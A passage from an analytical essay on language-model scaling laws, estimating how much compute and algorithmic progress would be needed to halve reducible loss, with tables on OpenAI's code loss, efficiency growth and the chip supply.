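Faster growth in compute can also hide a fall in γ. Suppose γ fell from 0.178 to 0.10 just as a developer's effective compute went from growing 4-fold each year to growing 12-fold. The curve against time would show no visible kink, although each further halving of the gap would now take about a thousand times the compute instead of 49 times.

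The next table uses the formula to estimate roughly what METR's two slopes require, assuming a loss of 0.90 at the turning point and an exponent of 0.178. That exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Gap at the turning point (nats) | Yearly growth in effective compute before | Yearly growth in effective compute after |
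|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.5 times | 19 times |

Epoch AI estimates, as quoted earlier, that the compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, and better methods should have added to that. Growth in the slow years was only 1.1 to 1.5 times a year, which is far lower, whichever floor in the table is used. The slow years therefore look stranger than the fast ones, which again favours gw's explanation.

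With a floor of 0.6, growth of 19 times a year looks too fast to be normal, but it only has to last a short time. Nine months at METR's faster rate would lower the loss from 0.90 to about 0.78 and the gap above the floor from 0.30 to 0.18, which would take about 16 times the effective compute. Missing two years of fourfold annual growth would leave a backlog of that size, even if methods didn't improve. If the exponent were 0.10, the same nine months would take about 140 times the effective compute, more than a hardware backlog could account for.

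Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show whether the 2026 models simply used more compute, but it wouldn't isolate γ, because each model in the series also came with newer methods and data. In small experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that such changes between 2019 and 2025 could be worth a factor of 12 for data and 3.7 for model design. A line through models of different generations would therefore be steeper than the line for any one set of methods.

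Over-training would also distort the curve. Patel and Han say that leading models now train on up to 100 times as much text, relative to their size, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. With γ = 0.178, and assuming equal exponents for size and data, over-training by a factor of 100 makes the gap about 36% larger than it would be at the best ratio. Offsetting that takes about 5.5 times the compute. If OpenAI over-trained its models more heavily during the plateau and less heavily in 2026, that change alone would flatten the curve during the plateau and steepen it in 2026.

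To detect a bend, an outsider would need something closer to what developers use internally:

1. The training compute, parameters and training tokens of each model, with active and total parameters given separately for mixture-of-experts models.
2. For at least two generations of methods, a series of smaller runs that differ only in scale, so that one can fit a floor and an exponent to each generation.
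3. Losses per byte, with the same context length for every model, on several kinds of recent text as well as code.
4. The forecast that the developer made for each large run before training it, and the error.

Much of this presumably exists, since OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller runs in 2023. The last item would reveal the least about how a model was built. It may also be the most useful, because a bend in the curve would make a series of large models all miss their forecasts in the same direction.

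### How much of the gap the fall closed

The loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, a drop of 0.15, or 16% of the total. The share of the gap this closed depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which Pachocki's figures don't determine. The floor must be between zero, for a perfectly predictable codebase, and 0.76. The last two columns of the table again use an exponent of 0.178.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Gap at 0.91 | Gap at 0.76 | Share of the gap closed | Effective compute for that fall | Effective compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
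|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | 41 times | 25 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 58% | 130 times | 290 times |

Three and a half years of work closed nearly half of the gap if the floor is 0.6, or a quarter of it if the floor is 0.3. The published losses fit both floors equally well, but the next step, to 0.69, would take ten times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.6 as it would if the floor is 0.3.

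Holding the exponent fixed exaggerates how much we could learn from past compute. A fit with a lower floor usually has a lower exponent too, as the refits of the Chinchilla law showed. With a floor of zero and Kaplan's original exponent of 0.050, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 37 times the effective compute, close to the 41 times for a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.178. So even if OpenAI published the compute for both models, two points would not be enough to distinguish these laws. Their predictions differ more for the future step from 0.76 to 0.69, which would take 7 times the effective compute with the floor of zero and 25 times with the floor of 0.6.

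Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think the floor is just below 0.76, which would make the latest models almost perfect at predicting this code. If a model does reach 0.68, the gap between 0.76 and the floor must be at least 0.08 nats. That is somewhat more than the 0.06 nats assumed for the 10^27 FLOP run, though the two figures refer to different kinds of text. To be 90% sure whether a model or an OpenAI engineer had written a piece of code, an ideal judge would need at most 22 tokens at a gap of 0.08 nats, and about 11 at 0.16.

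A longer context lowers the floor. If OpenAI gave its newer models more of the codebase to read during the test, part of the fall in loss came from the lower floor instead of a smaller gap.

### What a lower loss bought in capability

Small differences in loss, such as 0.08 or 0.15 nats per token, add up over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 1,000-token file from OpenAI's codebase about 10^65 times the probability that GPT-4 does. The factor between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is about 10^35, and users noticed a large improvement between those two models. If the floor is near 0.6, the fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 also roughly halved the remaining gap. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each closed about the same share of the gap.

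However, nobody can predict a model's abilities from its loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The forecast of transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 shares this weakness, because it extrapolates from one striking case, the mathematics at 0.76, and mathematical ability also depends on training that the loss doesn't measure.

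Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The scores may be on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks and uses numbers of about this size. If so, the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured for the leading models, 16.6 points a year.

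A weaker model can have a lower loss. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-5.2, which had been trained to reason at length before answering, was much better at solving problems. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan made the same general point in his reply to Pachocki, writing that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, including scores on the ECI, with almost no change in loss.

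Part of the reason is that when OpenAI measures loss, the model has to assign a probability to each token of existing code without first writing out any reasoning. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers, does not lower the measured perplexity. The loss therefore measures what a network can do in a single step, while a benchmark may let it take thousands of steps.

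METR researchers have used this difference to explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026 while neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In a METR note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss, and both indices let models use output tokens freely. The balance between better base models and better use of output tokens has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Capability could therefore have risen fairly steadily, first because models learned to use long reasoning and later because the base models improved.

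The three offer this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Some evidence from before 2026 fits it. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, capabilities began to rise faster when developers used more reinforcement learning, let models produce reasoning tokens and used more compute to run them. Three of Epoch AI's four metrics accelerated. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

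The timing at different companies also suggests that loss and capability have separate causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, breaks down the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger thinks Anthropic's change reflects the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, and doubts that coding agents helping with AI development are needed to explain it. Neither date matches the break in OpenAI's loss in February 2026. The dates are approximate because the data for individual companies are sparse and noisy.

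Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the most useful estimate of how much capability comes from a lower loss and how much from everything else. It covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text more recent than its training data and corrected for differences between tokenisers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from this loss and the release date. The formula explains 90% of the variation in the scores.

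At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened even if loss had not fallen. The sample is small, and release date is a proxy for everything that improved over the period. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish no weights.

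His measurements also bear on Ord's objection about code. The result was similar whether he measured loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other text, which suggests that the growing share of code in training doesn't distort the result much, at least for open models. But each of his three collections combined three datasets, and the losses on individual datasets didn't always agree as closely, which matters because OpenAI's series uses a single small dataset.

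A model's training budget doesn't determine its capability either. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examines thousands of public models and finds that those trained with equal budgets can have very different abilities because of what their developers do after pretraining. The best score reliably achievable with a given amount of compute was more regular, following an S-shaped curve that stayed stable over time for most tasks, with mathematical reasoning as the main exception.

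This matters for Pachocki's policy proposal, under which each company would commit not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Two of these, in Lorica's summary, are that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. If Ivanov's estimate applied to these companies, holding the loss constant would slow their progress by about half.

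A model could become far better at mathematics or programming through reinforcement learning while its loss stayed at 0.76 and its gap to an ideal predictor stayed the same. Rapidly rising benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that the gap is nearly closed.

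## Whether better methods shift the curve or steepen it

The compute estimates for targets A, B and C assume that developers keep using the methods behind the fitted laws. Better methods could reduce the compute needed to reach every loss by the same factor, which shifts the curve of gap against compute sideways. They could also raise the exponent γ, which makes the curve steeper. The two changes can be equally useful for a nearby target, but a steeper curve would reduce the compute needed for a distant target by a much larger factor.

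Suppose a new method needs 1/f of the compute that the old one needed for any given loss. A run of compute C then matches a run of fC by the old method, so its effective compute is fC. The gap becomes K·(fC)^(−γ), so cutting the original run's gap by a factor k takes

log₁₀(k)/γ − log₁₀(f)

orders of magnitude more compute. A tenfold gain in efficiency saves one order of magnitude at every target. If the exponent rises to γ′ instead, and the gap at 10^27 FLOP stays the same, the cost is log₁₀(k)/γ′. Doubling the exponent then halves the number of orders of magnitude.

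| Orders of magnitude above 10^27 FLOP | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.15 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| γ = 0.15, method ten times as efficient | 1.0 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| γ = 0.30 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Nobody has shown a doubling of the exponent for language models. A rise from 0.178 to 0.198 would save 0.2 orders of magnitude of compute at target A, 0.6 at target B and 1.7 at target C. A tenfold gain in efficiency would save more compute than this rise at targets A and B, but less at target C.

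A steeper curve must cross the old one at some compute C₀. To match a run of the steeper method at compute C, the old method needs (C/C₀)^(γ′/γ − 1) times as much compute. Below C₀ this factor is less than 1, so the steeper method can look worse in small experiments even though it is more efficient in runs larger than C₀.

### How fast efficiency has grown

Efficiency is usually estimated to grow about threefold a year. The estimate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of test text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. In this scaling law, each parameter and each token becomes more useful over time. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor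 of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The conference version of the paper gives a much wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

Other estimates are no more precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several for pretraining, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year and error bars from about 1.1 to 300. Most of these studies compare existing models, and developers often don't disclose how much compute a model used. The newsletter's author concedes that the 2024 paper assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. The author guesses 10 times a year, but that includes gains from training after pretraining.

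*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, by taking the fall in the price of running open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate and a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the price of running a model and the compute needed to train it to a given loss are different quantities.

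### Gains that depend on the size of the run

An average growth rate doesn't show whether the curve shifted or became steeper. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer and replaced its modern features, such as its optimiser and its way of encoding word order, with older ones. Most of these features had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

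Gundlach's team found the missing gains by comparing LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the loss and measured the compute each design needed to reduce the remaining gap to a given size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a gap of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Their transformer had a compute exponent of 0.093, and the two ratios imply an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, halving the gap takes roughly 30,000 times the compute for an LSTM and 1,700 times for a transformer. Reversing four improvements made since 2017 hardly changed the transformer's exponent.

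The other gain that grew with scale came from replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's. Under Kaplan's allocation, training tokens grow only as C^0.27, so the data term in the corrected Chinchilla law shrinks as C^(−0.10) and eventually makes up most of the reducible loss. A developer who followed that advice would have ended up on a curve with an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.178. Switching to Chinchilla's allocation therefore steepened the curve, but developers can make that correction only once.

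Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, these results give a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 1,309, and everything else for about 2.6. The extrapolation is long because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and at 10^17 for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning at each size might have improved the LSTM's scaling.

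If they are right, the measured growth rate of efficiency depends heavily on the reference method. In their example, a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and changes nothing else. Efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because larger runs benefit more from the transformer's steeper curve, but efficiency relative to dense transformers stays at a constant factor of two.

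The exponent of 0.178 comes from transformers, so it already includes their advantage over LSTMs. Multiplying a transformer's compute by the historical growth in efficiency would count that advantage twice. The part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale is a factor of 2.6 in eleven years, or only about 9% a year.

### Data, models and a company's own curves

Patel and Han tested better training data, which Gundlach's team did not, by pairing model recipes with text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a much larger crawl. At 10^19 FLOP, they found gains of 12 times from data and 3.7 times from models. These gains were largely independent of each other, so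 together they come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The model improvements alone come to 1.24 times a year.

These figures don't convert directly into a reduction in reducible loss. A model predicts text better when it resembles the model's training data, so Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their losses. Filtering out pages that don't help with such benchmarks could raise the scores without improving predictions of ordinary web text.

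They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so developers would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Many of the model improvements made larger runs possible by preventing instability or saving memory, and a comparison at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

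A company's own result from September 2026 suggests faster progress. Magic, which develops coding models, trained a series of models with about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP and tested them on unseen text. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, on private code with 1/48 of the compute. If that gain shifted the curve without steepening it, at γ = 0.178, it would almost exactly halve the gap.

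The factor varies widely with the text, from 21 on mathematics papers to 120 on computer science papers. Magic chose its data for coding and AI research and gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so part of the gain probably comes from choosing which text to predict well. For comparison, Magic cites a gain of 2.5 times from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, open models that the Chinese company Moonshot released about a year apart. That gain is close to the usual estimate.

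Magic's figures can't show whether its curve is steeper than its rivals', because they cover a series of its own models but only one or two from each competitor. Its advantage over DeepSeek is larger for V4 Pro than for the smaller V4 Flash (48 against 29 on private code). A steeper curve would produce this pattern, but two models are too few to establish a slope. Magic's own losses on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194 bits per byte as compute increased. Under a power law with γ = 0.178, each tenfold step in compute should lower the loss by two thirds as much as the step before. The last step lowered it by only two fifths as much, and the results on research papers and mathematics slowed similarly. The compute labels are round numbers, so the steps may be unequal, which may explain part of the slowdown.

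### Claims about the exponent itself

A few papers measure the exponent under different methods. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) claim to have raised it by changing attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Their 2-simplicial attention scores triples of tokens instead of the usual pairs, which takes so much more compute that they restrict it to a small window and use it only in every fourth layer. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 1, 2 and 3.5 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens and measured the loss on answers to four benchmarks. The new attention gave no consistent gain at 1 billion active parameters and lowered the loss by 0.5% to 2.3% at 3.5 billion. From this they calculate that the exponent for model size is 7% to 20% higher.

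The evidence is thin, because each exponent comes from a straight line through three points with no floor subtracted, and the comparison holds parameters and tokens equal but not compute. Even if the result is correct, γ rises by a smaller percentage than α, because it also depends on the exponent for data. Raising α by 20% in the corrected Chinchilla law raises γ from 0.178 to 0.195. Halving the gap would then take 35 times the compute instead of 49, and target B would take 5.1 orders of magnitude instead of 5.6.

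A more careful study found a shift. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a memory of fixed size through the text. They trained this hybrid alongside an ordinary transformer and a purely recurrent network, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and settings. The three designs had statistically indistinguishable exponents. When α and β were fixed at 0.22 for all three, the data coefficient B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid.

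Matching the hybrid's 12% lower data coefficient by adding data would take 1.77 times as many tokens, because the data term shrinks so slowly. With the small difference in the size coefficient included, and assuming equal floors, switching to the hybrid has about the same effect as doubling the compute. At these exponents, doubling the compute makes the gap only 7% smaller.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This projection uses the fits with free exponents, whose uncertainties overlap. At 10^22 FLOP, the interval for the difference in loss includes zero. Those fits give γ = 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid, which is no evidence that the hybrid's curve is steeper. Both values add to the evidence that γ may be closer to 0.10 than to 0.178.

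An even more radical change of method had a similar result. Most language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token at a time. Diffusion models start with a masked or random passage and refine all of it over several steps. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds at five training budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The loss fell with compute at similar rates, but the diffusion models needed 14 to 32 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The loss reported for diffusion models is only an upper bound, so the true difference may be smaller. The budgets also span only a factor of about 17, and the fitted curves have no term for irreducible loss, so a modest difference in γ could have gone unnoticed.

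Better data is the most promising exception. Roy and colleagues describe it as the only positive result on changing exponents, citing work by Sorscher and colleagues (2022), among others, on pruning, which means ranking training examples and keeping only the most useful. Gundlach and colleagues report that Sorscher's team found error can fall exponentially with the amount of data if the ranking is right. Each halving of the error would then take a fixed number of additional examples instead of a fixed multiple of the dataset, which would completely change the outlook for target C.

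Later comparisons of web text have found less dramatic effects. In a large study cited by Gundlach's team, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own filtered dataset, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Pruning also requires more raw text. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, training at 10^27 FLOP already takes 50 trillion tokens, so keeping one token in ten would mean collecting 500 trillion.

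### Where the exponent might come from

A good theory of the exponent would show whether anyone can raise it. One proposal derives the exponent from the geometry of the data. Each data point has many coordinates, but the points may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A network with N parameters can divide a d-dimensional surface into roughly N patches, each with width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the error in a patch shrinks as its width to some power c, the size term shrinks as N^(−c/d). Under this proposal, raising the exponent would require simpler data, or a network that represents the same data in fewer dimensions or approximates it more accurately within each patch. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold.

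Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns many separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. In the version Merrill's team uses, the k-th most common skill occurs with a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the n most common skills has a remaining gap proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the size term shrinks as N^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples, a model can learn roughly D^(1/(α+1)) skills from D tokens, and the data term shrinks as D^(−α/(α+1)).

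The theory therefore predicts β from α. For Merrill's transformer, with α = 0.252, it predicts β = 0.201, close to the measured 0.213. But for the corrected Chinchilla law it predicts 0.258, about five standard errors below the fitted 0.366.

Merrill and colleagues extend the theory to explain their hybrid. They suppose that some skills don't suit a given design, so it can only approximate them with a large lookup table, which takes more parameters and examples. A more flexible design needs fewer such tables. This lowers the coefficients A and B, and perhaps the floor, but doesn't change the exponents, which depend only on how common each skill is. However, one of their own results fits this explanation poorly, because a variant of the recurrent layer that theory suggests is less flexible scaled about as well.

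In this theory, choosing the data can raise the exponent, but only to a limit. Suppose a developer could identify the skill behind every piece of text and train on equal amounts of text for each skill, rather than far more than necessary for the common ones. The number of skills learned would then be proportional to the number of tokens, D, and the data term would shrink as D^(−α), like the size term. The value of 1/γ would fall from 1 + 2/α to 2/α, so the factor by which compute must grow to halve the gap would be half as large as before, whatever the value of α. That would save one order of magnitude of compute at target B and three at target C. Real text isn't labelled by skill, however, and may contain too few examples of the rarest ones.

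Cagnetta and colleagues, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which they describe as n^(−r). Counts from D tokens contain random noise of about D^(−1/2), so a correlation is detectable only out to a distance of about D^(1/(2r)). The second is Hilberg's decline in entropy with longer context, where the excess over the final value shrinks as n^(−s). If the model quickly learns to use everything within the detectable distance, the gap caused by limited data shrinks as

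D^(−s/(2r)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the measured values are s = 0.325 and r = 0.88, which give a predicted data exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for WikiText is 0.141. Both predictions roughly matched the learning curves of transformers trained on the same text. This is the most impressive of the three theories because it predicts the exponent without being fitted to the learning curves. However, the test covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and current models use contexts thousands of times longer.

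If the theory holds at that scale, many network designs share an exponent set by the text, and better designs only shift the curve. Cagnetta's team leaves open whether some undiscovered design could steepen it. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learned artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure from less data than the theory allows.

### Random graphs and simplified language

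The theory of separate skills traces the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, where a few skills are common and most are rare. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law without such data. They drew a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links in which every point had roughly the same number of links. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point in random walks on the graph, where each step follows one of the current point's links, chosen with equal probability. Nothing in these walks follows a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data, and an exponential curve fitted much worse.

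They then trained similar networks on simplified versions of language. The simplest was bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before. For the next two, they sampled text from one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on educational web pages. The last column of the table gives 2^(1/α + 1/β), calculated from the average exponents.

| Training text | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute multiple to halve the gap |
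|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 7 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 16 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Educational web pages, standard settings | 0.35 | 0.51 | 28 |

Simpler text clearly gives a steeper curve, mainly because the size exponent rises. This is little help to a developer who wants a model to predict ordinary writing, because simplifying the text would change the task.

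The data exponent also depends on the method. With enough data, a program that counts how often each point follows another would reduce its gap on the random walks as 1/D, an exponent of 1, while the transformer's exponent on the same walks was 0.75. Both values exceed the limit of 1/2 that Hoffmann and colleagues cite for the usual training methods, so that limit does not apply to every task.

The training settings may also change the exponent. All the rows except the last use maximal update parameterisation, a rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. Under this rule, the size exponent for the web pages rose from about 0.35 to about 0.5, nearly the same as for text from a two-layer transformer. If the data exponent stayed at 0.51, γ would rise from 0.21 to 0.25. Barkeshli's team calls this evidence preliminary. The networks had only two or four layers,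 and the runs also differed in context length and batch size. Changing the settings is still the most practical approach here, because it requires neither a new design nor new text, and researchers could test it at larger scales.

### Converting efficiency growth into halvings a year

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and physical compute stays the same, the gap halves γ·log₂(g) times a year. The table gives how long each halving takes for the corrected Chinchilla exponent and for the lower exponent that several newer fits suggest.

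| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Years per halving, γ = 0.178 | Years per halving, γ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI newsletter, with post-training | 10 times | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 times | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, relative to LSTMs | 2.1 times | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| Patel and Han, data and models | 1.9 times | 6.2 | 11 |
| Patel and Han, models only | 1.24 times | 18 | 32 |
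| Gundlach and colleagues, without gains that depend on scale | 1.09 times | 45 | 80 |

A rate of 3 times a year is a generous assumption for the gap on a fixed kind of text. The estimate of 10 includes gains that don't lower the loss, and the estimates of 3 and 2.1 include the transformer's advantage over LSTMs. The bottom two rows are probably too low because they leave out gains from better data. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because the company hasn't published the compute behind it.

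If better methods triple compute efficiency each year and γ = 0.178, they alone would bring a 10^27 FLOP run to target A in 3.5 years, target B in 12 and target C in 35. With γ = 0.10, the same growth would take 6, 21 and 63 years. Growth in physical compute would shorten these times. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a limit on compute would also slow progress in methods if most efficiency gains come from training at larger scale.

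## How many halvings the available compute can buy

The largest AI data centre known in late 2026 could not halve the reducible loss of a 10^27 FLOP run with present methods, even if the whole site trained one model for nine months. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, each halving takes 49 times as much compute, so training with C FLOP gives 0.178 × log₂(C/10^27) halvings.

### The largest runs so far

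The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have almost certainly followed, but the leading companies publish no compute figures for them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a *New York Times* estimate of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 50 million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018. Estimates on internet forums range from 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of early 2026. Posters calculate these from the chips and electric power each company had. For example, 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

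A starting point of 10^27 FLOP is therefore reasonable for 2026, though it is twice the compute of the largest run Epoch AI lists. The difference matters little here, because halving the compute makes the gap only 13% larger. If a developer used part of the total for reinforcement learning, that part barely reduced the loss.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Recent growth may have been slower. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so if GPT-6 Astra took 10^27, compute grew 50-fold in roughly three and a half years, or about threefold a year. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, so its trend is based mostly on earlier models.

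### Why training runs cannot keep outgrowing the chip supply

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which is regularly updated, gives the first, second, third and fifth rates below. The growth of the world total comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the growth in run length comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis.

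| Quantity | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model runs | 5 times | 2020 |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5 times | – |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 2024 |
| World total of AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | 2022 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 2023 |
| Length of the largest runs | 1.4 times | 2020 |

The world total is past sales minus retired chips. It has grown by more than 2.5 times a year because sales rose about sixfold in 2023. If sales now keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total's growth rate will approach the same figure. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would then need a share of the world's chips that doubles each year.

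By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. At 40% use, these would produce 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, or 250 times the compute of a 10^27 FLOP training run. If the largest run's share of this supply doubled every year, it would reach the whole supply in eight years. In practice the limit would come sooner, since companies also need chips for experiments and for serving their users, and no company has all of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide uncertainty for each. OpenAI divided its compute that year about equally between serving users and research, which includes training.

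For a while, a developer can increase its training compute faster than the chip supply grows by training for longer, giving one run a larger share of its own chips, or taking a larger share of the world's chips. Training for longer helps only up to a point, because if the model has to be ready by a fixed date, an earlier start ties the run to older chips and methods. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of a run of length ℓ is proportional to ℓ·e^(−rℓ), which is highest when ℓ = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 per year and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

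Epoch AI reports the same median, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects the largest runs to reach the limit around May 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Slower progress in methods would make slightly longer runs worthwhile, which would offset a small part of the slowdown. If methods improve by a factor of only 1.9 a year, the lower estimate from Patel and Han, the best length is nearly 13 months.

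Leading AI companies can keep increasing their share of the world's chips for only a few more years. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by about a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

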